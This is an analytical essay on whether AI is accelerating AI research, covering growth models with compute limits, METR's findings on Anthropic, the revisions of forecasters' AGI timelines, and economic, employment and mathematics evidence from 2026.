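A doubled pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. When AI does all the research, software progress accelerates if λ (how much extra effort helps) is larger than β (how quickly ideas get harder to find).

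The earlier example of acceleration, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, treated research effort as labour alone. Suppose instead that it combines labour L with compute for experiments C, and that each carries half the weight:

(dS/dt) / S = (L^½ × C^½)^λ × S^(−β)

On a fixed stock of chips, C stays the same while L rises in proportion to the software quality S. Only half of λ then contributes to growth, so its effective value is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The growth rate is proportional to S^(0.3−0.4), or S^(−0.1), so it falls as software improves. Each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. If the first takes six months, the first ten take about seven years and the next ten about 14. If labour were the only input, all twenty would take under four years.

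For these values of λ and β, progress accelerates only if labour's weight is above two-thirds, so Greenblatt's 0.55 would not be enough. If β were 0.2, the threshold would fall to one-third, and the same split between labour and compute would allow an explosion.

Companies also keep buying chips. In the version with equal weights, software's growth rate depends on C^0.3 × S^(−0.1). That rate holds steady when software doubles three times for every doubling of research compute, so a company that doubled its research compute every year would settle at three software doublings a year. Progress would be very fast, but it wouldn't keep accelerating unless compute growth also kept accelerating.

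### How tightly compute limits research

Both the equal weights and Greenblatt's are assumptions. Nobody has measured the weights directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and AI help and comparing what they discovered.

The interviews at Anthropic suggest that compute is becoming more of a limit as coding becomes less of one. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that another described being held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. The formula with equal weights would predict this when labour becomes cheap and chips don't.

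METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The finding could also hold even if progress depends heavily on compute, since Anthropic might buy more chips or move some from other uses. So although it is good evidence about the next year, it is much weaker evidence about a software explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

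AI can also get more out of each chip. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Many good ideas may therefore be cheap to find. But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is one of the main reasons compute might limit research, because a laboratory may need large runs to learn which ideas work at full scale.

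Better code for training a model also lets the same chips run more experiments. Claude's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test shows that this can help a great deal when the original code is slow. Anthropic warns against expecting the same speed-up in a real training run, where engineers have already found most of the easy improvements.

The evidence supports giving compute substantial weight, perhaps near half. It isn't precise enough to show whether the gain compounds, because small changes in β affect the answer as much as changes in the weights do. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that would help narrow the range, but Anthropic redacted them.

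### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra infers from METR's doubled pace of progress how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute still grows at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

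In a formula that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling its pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of that, Cotra puts the uplift at very roughly tenfold today, and compares it to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Hiring more people wouldn't have the same effect, since a team of ten never gets ten times as much done as one person.

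If the feedback loop keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation, in Cotra's words, gives superintelligence within a year. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the pace of progress is now twice the old one, and that it doubles again each time models make two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Models would then make 3.4 years' worth of progress in the next 12 months, and the pace would become infinite after about 17 months. Real progress would run into some limit first, but the calculation shows that modest compounding is enough for a very short timeline.

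The extrapolation assumes that the doubling is real, that AI caused most of it, and that each further improvement in AI speeds up research as much as the last one did. The third assumption is the weakest, because the squaring that makes today's uplift look so large also makes the next step harder. Unless research compute grows faster, doubling the pace of software progress again would take another fourfold increase in uplift, even if ideas don't get harder to find. Researchers would have to go from being about ten times faster at everything to about 40 times faster.

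Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls. The agreement adds little support for either number, because developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and Anthropic's staff answered the polls with emoji.

### Whether chips deserve part of the credit

When a company's researchers become faster, it has a good reason to give them more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas will have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the gain to labour and 45% to research compute if both grow by the same factor. AI's part of METR's 80% would then be about 44 percentage points. METR ruled out faster growth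 in training compute, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments.

This also changes Cotra's estimate. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of software progress with labour alone requires an uplift of about 7.4. If research compute also triples relative to its usual growth, an uplift of three is enough.

How much of the acceleration to credit to compute depends partly on how one counts, since Anthropic might not have bought the chips if AI hadn't made them worth having. The split between compute and AI matters more for forecasts, because a company can give all its researchers a better model in a day but can't triple its supply of chips every few months. If much of the recent acceleration came from moving existing chips into research, that source will run out. Tadepalli's argument is weaker if extra chips quickly become more expensive, because Anthropic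 would then have added fewer of them and more of the acceleration would be due to AI.

### The sceptical readings, and what would tell them apart

Larger models could explain the acceleration without any feedback loop. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Scores from Anthropic's internal models weaken that argument, since they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible. METR's finding on training compute also counts against it. The argument could still be partly right if Anthropic fell behind for a while before October 2025 and then caught up, because a slow period followed by an ordinary one looks like acceleration.

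A second worry is that training on tasks with checkable answers has made Anthropic's models better at the kind of test in its index. As models master the easier benchmarks, the index also comes to depend on a few hard ones, so success on one type of problem can change the score a lot. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and says the link to broader ability is uncertain.

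On the third reading, AI is helping research a great deal, but harder problems will offset that help. Research would become ever more automated while capabilities improved at a steady or falling rate. Cotra agrees that ideas get harder to find, and the disagreement is about whether AI's help will grow fast enough to outweigh this.

Each reading predicts something different for the coming year:

| Reading | Anthropic's index | Other evidence |
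|---|---|---|
| The gain compounds | Rises well above twice the old pace and keeps speeding up | AI makes important contributions to training without people |
| Larger models | Falls back towards the old pace until the next jump in size | Smaller models improve no faster than before |
| Benchmark tuning | Keeps rising quickly | Scores on outsiders' new tests and on whole jobs rise more slowly |
| Harder problems | Stays near twice the old pace or slows | Uplift keeps growing without a matching rise in progress |
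| More research compute | Speeds up and slows down with spending on experiments | Acceleration is weaker at companies short of chips |

Six months will probably be too short to tell whether the gain is compounding, holding steady or disappearing. In a simple calculation, compounding makes progress over the first half-year average about 2.5 times the old pace, compared with 2 times if the pace holds. Both figures fall within METR's current interval. Over a full year, the compounding average would be 3.4, which is outside the interval. A return to the old pace would also be much clearer after a year.

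Public scores alone aren't enough to distinguish compounding from a surge in research compute, because both would raise the index in the same way. Telling them apart requires data from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their compute, and gave a first set of Anthropic's own figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

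## How forecast dates moved from decades to years

METR's November estimate led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward within two weeks. Their forecasts are hard to compare with older ones because "AI timelines" may refer to transformative AI, Amodei's "powerful AI", superintelligence or one of three milestones that the AI Futures Project uses. The first, an Automated Coder, is AI good enough that a leading lab would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

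Someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 and someone who expects AI to automate every job in 2040 may not disagree about anything.

### From mid-century to the 2030s

In 2021 Karnofsky estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2060, and Cotra's biological anchors model put the 50% date at about 2055. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved to a personal median of about 2040, partly because Cotra now thought that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to count as transformative.

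Larger groups moved the same way. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2022, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In late 2023, that date was 2047. But their date for when AI could fully automate every occupation was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical date for a first general AI moved from around the middle of the century in 2021 to the early 2030s by early 2025.

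MacAskill and Moorhouse gave a looser forecast in 2025, when they thought it fairly likely that AI would match people across research within ten or twenty years.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has moved much further. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040. In March 2026 he wrote that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, and that existing trends were consistent with transformative AI in one to four years (reported in Wiblin, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). By November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down (interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

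### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed series of forecasts. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) released *AI 2027*, their median forecasts were later than 2027. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, was 2030.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
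|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates first moved later. Over 2025, Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI went from 2031 to 2035, partly because the team had corrected its model and partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed developers down. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

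Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of this. New data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four, which brings the date for a target ten doublings away forward by 15 months. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one. This second change, a judgement about one model, removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months.

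In August, Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder was January 2030. In November, he thought an AI that could also replace the researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The change is larger than the gap between those dates because the November forecast was for a more capable AI.

### How AI 2027 has scored so far

The project also checks its scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised this figure to roughly 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They calculated that at 75% of the predicted pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

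The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The speed-up that AI gave to research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, did worst, at only about 17% of the predicted level by the team's own estimate. Benchmark scores and spending on data centres did much better. Part of the shortfall in the research speed-up arose because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

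Lifland and colleagues considered the early-2026 chapter on automated coding very accurate, but they saw no sign that China had gathered its AI projects into one national effort and made computing power a priority, as it does in the mid-2026 chapter. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey they used, though they wondered if they had picked a poor measure. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the fictional OpenBrain, since neither was yet safe from its own AI agents. In the story, OpenBrain hurries because of the Chinese project, so a good score for pace is weak evidence that the race would unfold as written.

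### A simple model of when coding becomes automatic

The August update added two ways of dating an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The team prefers uplift because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the simple version of the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would give and d is the doubling time, the wait is

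d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The date is May 2028. Other starting points and doubling times give these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
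| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

Each of these inputs has some support. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in a survey, while METR's second trial found 1.04 to 1.2, a range METR thought was too low. With an uplift of 1.04 and a five-month doubling time, the wait would be nearly four years. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds only three and a half months.

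The doubling time comes mainly from the staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview had been an unusually large jump, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still right and the date moves by only one doubling. But the doubling time is wrong if staff exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, and the model would not reveal the error.

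Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### What changed in November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that overall progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. On this measure, reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, research speed-up had been the scenario's least accurate prediction, so either the world had changed very quickly or one of the estimates was badly wrong.

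All the contributors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their simple extrapolations had the researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. One was based on the rate of improvement in AI's research judgement, another on the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, and a third on staff reports of their own productivity.

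The full model gave a much earlier median, February 2027, but only after the team discarded every simulation whose November 2026 speed-up didn't match METR's estimate. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual group of simulations. The team couldn't confidently say why the model had gone wrong. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

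If Anthropic's overall acceleration were only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times. Most of the reason for the November revision would disappear. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace all along.

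### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic officially told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, Greenblatt proposed a test of this forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Under his test, the forecast would clearly have failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of three things: run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work at most companies in most relevant fields, and automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs.

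Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance. He worked backwards from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first:

- By June 2026, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks, and research engineers would work almost three times as fast.
- By September, it would complete most tasks that take many months, with engineers about five times as fast.
- By December, it would fully automate research engineering.

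Judging by the tasks it can complete, AI is far behind this schedule, since OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The polls of Anthropic's staff suggest the opposite. Anthropic would be on schedule only if the polls were right and OpenAI's agents were unusually weak.

Greenblatt also underestimated some advances. He expected METR's time horizon to reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, but an early version of Mythos Preview had reached at least that by May. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a larger underestimate. On big software tasks with easily checked results, he had expected time horizons about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, time horizons were still two or three times shorter than on METR's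 tasks. He now expects faster progress than he did before.

A missed deadline would be only weak evidence against Anthropic's forecast. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic's "we expect" meant a probability of about 50%, while his own forecast was 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the result will favour his forecast by less than two to one (94% to 50%). If it does arrive, the result will favour Anthropic's by about eight to one (50% to 6%).

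### The case for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, argues in his essay *Broad timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of settling on an early or late one. Work that takes ten years to produce results may still be worth starting, because the transformation may be at least that far away. Precautions against a very early arrival are also worth taking.

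The AI Futures Project's own August forecasts had wide ranges around their medians. Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Brendan Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050.

In July, Wiblin gave reasons for taking the later dates seriously, although his own timelines had shortened by about a year in 2026. Nobody knows how many human skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. Current models may lack something essential, such as original insight or the ability to learn from a few examples. If computing power limits research, replacing a company's entire staff with AI might only double its pace.

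He adds that AI companies have been growing partly by taking chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and other computers. By 2030 they will be using so much of the world's chip output that they can't keep growing this way. If AI hasn't automated its own research by then, progress may slow, so the chance of a breakthrough in a given year could be higher before 2030 than just after it. A forecast with that shape has a long tail of later dates even if its median is early.

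### Erdil and Patel

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has shortened his timelines much less than most. In 2025 he expected AI to match the full range of human abilities in 2045 or later. He told podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that his median for full automation is now 2040. Patel described Erdil as giving around a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo as giving it over 50%. Erdil accepts that AI systems are improving quickly, but doubts that they could keep finding large improvements for long with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data.

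For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence. Both could be wrong, but it should be clear by the end of that year whose prediction was closer.

Patel had been one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines, because models don't learn on the job as people do. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

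He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics. Ord has pointed out that AI is starting to automate proofs but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without either ability. He thinks this kind of problem-solving is even more useful in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a method works and don't need a new theory to explain it. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might be enough to find many methods that work.

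The comparison is useful, but a proof is much easier to check than a new training method, which may work on a small model and then fail in a full-sized run. AI's success in mathematics is therefore some evidence that AI will have plenty of good ideas, but weaker evidence that companies will quickly find out which ones work.

### What the repeated revisions show

A forecaster can reasonably move a date in both directions. One who only moved it earlier would be making a predictable mistake, because a forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should revise now. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later through 2025 and earlier at every update in 2026. Runs of revisions in the same direction can mean that forecasters adjust too slowly, as Mowshowitz says, or that they follow the latest news too closely. With so few revisions, such runs can also happen by chance.

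Medians also exaggerate changes of opinion. If someone gives the forecast event a 3% chance of happening in each year of the mid-2030s, moving six percentage points of probability from before the median to after it delays the median by two years. Lifland's changes of opinion during 2025 may have been no larger than that. November's change was different, because an outcome that was very unlikely under the models appeared to have happened. The forecasters sensibly responded by distrusting the models, but this also means that the models' new dates deserve little weight.

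Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently, because they read the same reports and talk to each other. METR's report was the largest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Patel cites it too. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. Patel interviewed Christiano three days after publishing the essay. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview had moved his own dates even earlier.

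By a standard formula, if n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.7, ten forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation in this group, but averaging the forecasts of November 2026 probably means counting METR's findings several times.

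The move from decades to years has much broader support than the move to 2027. It began before ChatGPT and appears in surveys of thousands of researchers, in Metaculus forecasts and in the views of Erdil, who rejects the argument the others find most convincing. The case for 2027 depends heavily on one company's recent progress, which a small team estimated using evidence that few outsiders can see.

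## What the economy and the sciences show so far

Few outsiders can check how fast research is moving inside Anthropic, but figures on output, jobs and scientific results are public. If AI were already compressing decades of progress into years, some of those figures should have begun to change.

### American productivity and growth

American workers produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Output per hour grew about 1.2% from the previous quarter, an annual rate of 4.9%. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%.

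Quarterly productivity figures jump around, so the 4.9% is a poor guide to the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also estimated 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025. The yearly figure was 2.4%, so growth over the following two quarters must have averaged only about 1.3%. The 2.4% is only slightly above the 2.2% average for the current business cycle, which began three years before ChatGPT.

Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, or roughly half a percent a year on payrolls of about 160 million, so firms were producing much more with hardly any extra staff. AI may be part of the reason, but output per hour also rises when demand is strong and firms are nervous about hiring. Little of the gain came from factories, where productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the first estimate, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter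 of 2026* (2026).

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise output in two ways. When companies build data centres, the work counts as output immediately, even if nobody ever gains anything from the AI inside them. When other firms use AI to do more with the same staff, their productivity rises. Wiblin put AI investment by the big technology companies at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and Axios attributed November's upward revision of American growth partly to business investment in AI.

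Investment adds to growth only when it increases, and imported equipment doesn't count as American output. Suppose the companies spent $200 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, all of it in the United States, and half of the increase went on imported chips and machines. The other $100 billion would have added about a third of a percentage point to growth in an economy of about $30 trillion. If the companies spent the same total, $600 billion, in 2027, the build-out would add nothing to growth that year.

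Investment also raises output per hour by giving workers more equipment. Economists remove this effect when they calculate total factor productivity:

total factor productivity growth ≈ growth in output per hour − (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital's share is 40% and capital per hour grows by 3%, extra equipment accounts for 1.2 percentage points of a 2.4% rise in output per hour. The other 1.2 points come from everything else, including any effect AI has on the productivity of the people who use it. Acemoglu's forecast of less than a tenth of a point a year refers to this remainder.

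Official statistics can't yet detect an effect that small. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and another quarter of data raised average productivity growth for the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, a change more than twice as large as the annual effect Acemoglu predicts. The third-quarter figures also changed within five weeks, with the yearly increase given as 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and 2.4% in December.

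Some gains may never appear in GDP, which counts what people pay and so leaves out most of the value of a free chatbot. Firms spend time retraining staff and rebuilding their systems before they see any benefit, which makes them look less productive at first.

Statisticians generally value research that a company does for itself at what it cost, which is the most important gap in GDP data for the restated thesis. If AI let a lab's staff do twice as much research for the same money, measured output would stay the same until the results reached customers. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a company without showing up in GDP.

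### Jobs for young people

The strongest evidence that AI is changing employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from the company ADP for millions of American workers and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses.

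The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them rather than help them work. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers have gained in jobs that rely on experience.

In January, when the published gap was 16%, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the diagnosis was flawed. The researchers who measured the gap call their results descriptive. In a summary of the August version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked,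 and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody knows how large a part.

*Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the difference amounts to about 75,000 jobs a year. As in the United States, the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs was much smaller for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). But young people in exposed jobs also left them less often, and firms that used AI heavily had about as many employees as other firms.

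Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found much less, with employment generally growing between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not a job was exposed to AI. In Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, hiring fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, and almost 90% of the firms that had adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers. The headline of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* suggests that a second study in November reached a similar conclusion.

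| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records from one payroll company | Administrative records of contracts starting and ending | National statistics on employment and hiring |
| Young people | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29 |
| Main measure | Number employed | Permanent hires and departures | Number employed, and hires |
| Result | 19% gap between exposed and other jobs | Hires fell 21 points further in exposed jobs | Little difference by exposure |

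Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. If young people in a French occupation used to start 100 permanent jobs a year and leave 100, a 28% fall in hires and a 23% fall in departures would mean they now start 72 and leave 77. The occupation would shrink by five people a year, although there would be 28 fewer openings for new graduates. The American measure counts employees in a four-year age band, and it responds quickly to a fall in hiring because everyone ages out of the band within four years. If firms don't replace them, the number of young employees falls even when nobody loses a job.

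The Canadian age band is much wider and includes teenagers who work in shops and restaurants, so a fall in graduate hiring would be harder to see. Canada has also had trade disputes and weak consumer confidence, which could reduce hiring in all kinds of jobs and hide a smaller effect of AI. Even the Canadian evidence is mixed, as the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work, relative to others, than they used to.

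Researchers usually estimate exposure by rating what AI could do in each occupation, then compare the ratings with employment data, a method described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. These ratings don't record whether a particular employer uses AI. The French researchers did have a survey of firms' AI use, and they found no significant difference in total employment among those firms. France's DG Trésor, part of the finance ministry, concluded that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of it is still modest.

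### What people pay for AI and how much they use it

AI companies' revenue has changed far faster than productivity or employment. By Wiblin's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026 and had been growing at a pace of 85-fold a year. At that pace, it would equal world output in early 2028, so growth has to slow.

Anthropic has achieved this growth while charging more than its models cost to run. The share of revenue left after that cost rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May. Demand for computing has also raised the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, by half since December 2025, though chips normally get cheaper as they age. Firms don't usually keep spending this much on something useless, but some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, and others may still be experimenting.

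Even so, the sums are small compared with the economy. In July Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 0.2% of a world economy of about $120 trillion. If customers gained three dollars for every dollar they paid, the total benefit would be about half a percent of world output, spread over many countries and several years. An industry can grow this fast and still have little effect on a country's productivity statistics.

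Surveys show that many firms use AI but few have gained much from it so far. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of the year, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of the firms using it, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to using it more, cited by 38%, was a lack of uses for it. But firms expected larger gains, and a moderate fall in employment, within three years.

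In Canada, 35.9% of workers used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. A worker who asked a chatbot one question in those 12 months counts as a user, whereas AI companies' revenue rises with how much work people give AI. If so many firms already use AI, new customers can't explain most of the growth in revenue, and much of it must come from heavy users, such as programmers running agents, who are buying far more than before.

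### A year of mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the field in which AI has most clearly changed what people know. Among the results of 2026:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He thought the number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model showed that it can grow substantially faster. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported.
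- By July, the model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, and held that if such a map passes a simple test at every point, another polynomial map can undo it.
- On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest known puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).
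- In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. OpenAI proved that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859, was also proved with AI that month.

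Mathematics suits AI so well because its results can be checked, as the Jacobian counterexample shows. Checking it only requires confirming that the map passes the test and that it sends two different points to the same place, so no map could undo it. Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, while a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. Longer proofs take more work to check, but the program Lean can verify every step once someone has written the proof in its language.

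In mathematics, an AI system can try thousands of ideas, discard the failures and learn from the successes without waiting for physical experiments. Mistakes use up only computing time. Mathematicians have also written down most of what they know, and the jobs where young Americans are losing ground likewise rely on knowledge found in textbooks. A finished proof needs no further work, unlike a promising molecule, which takes years to develop.

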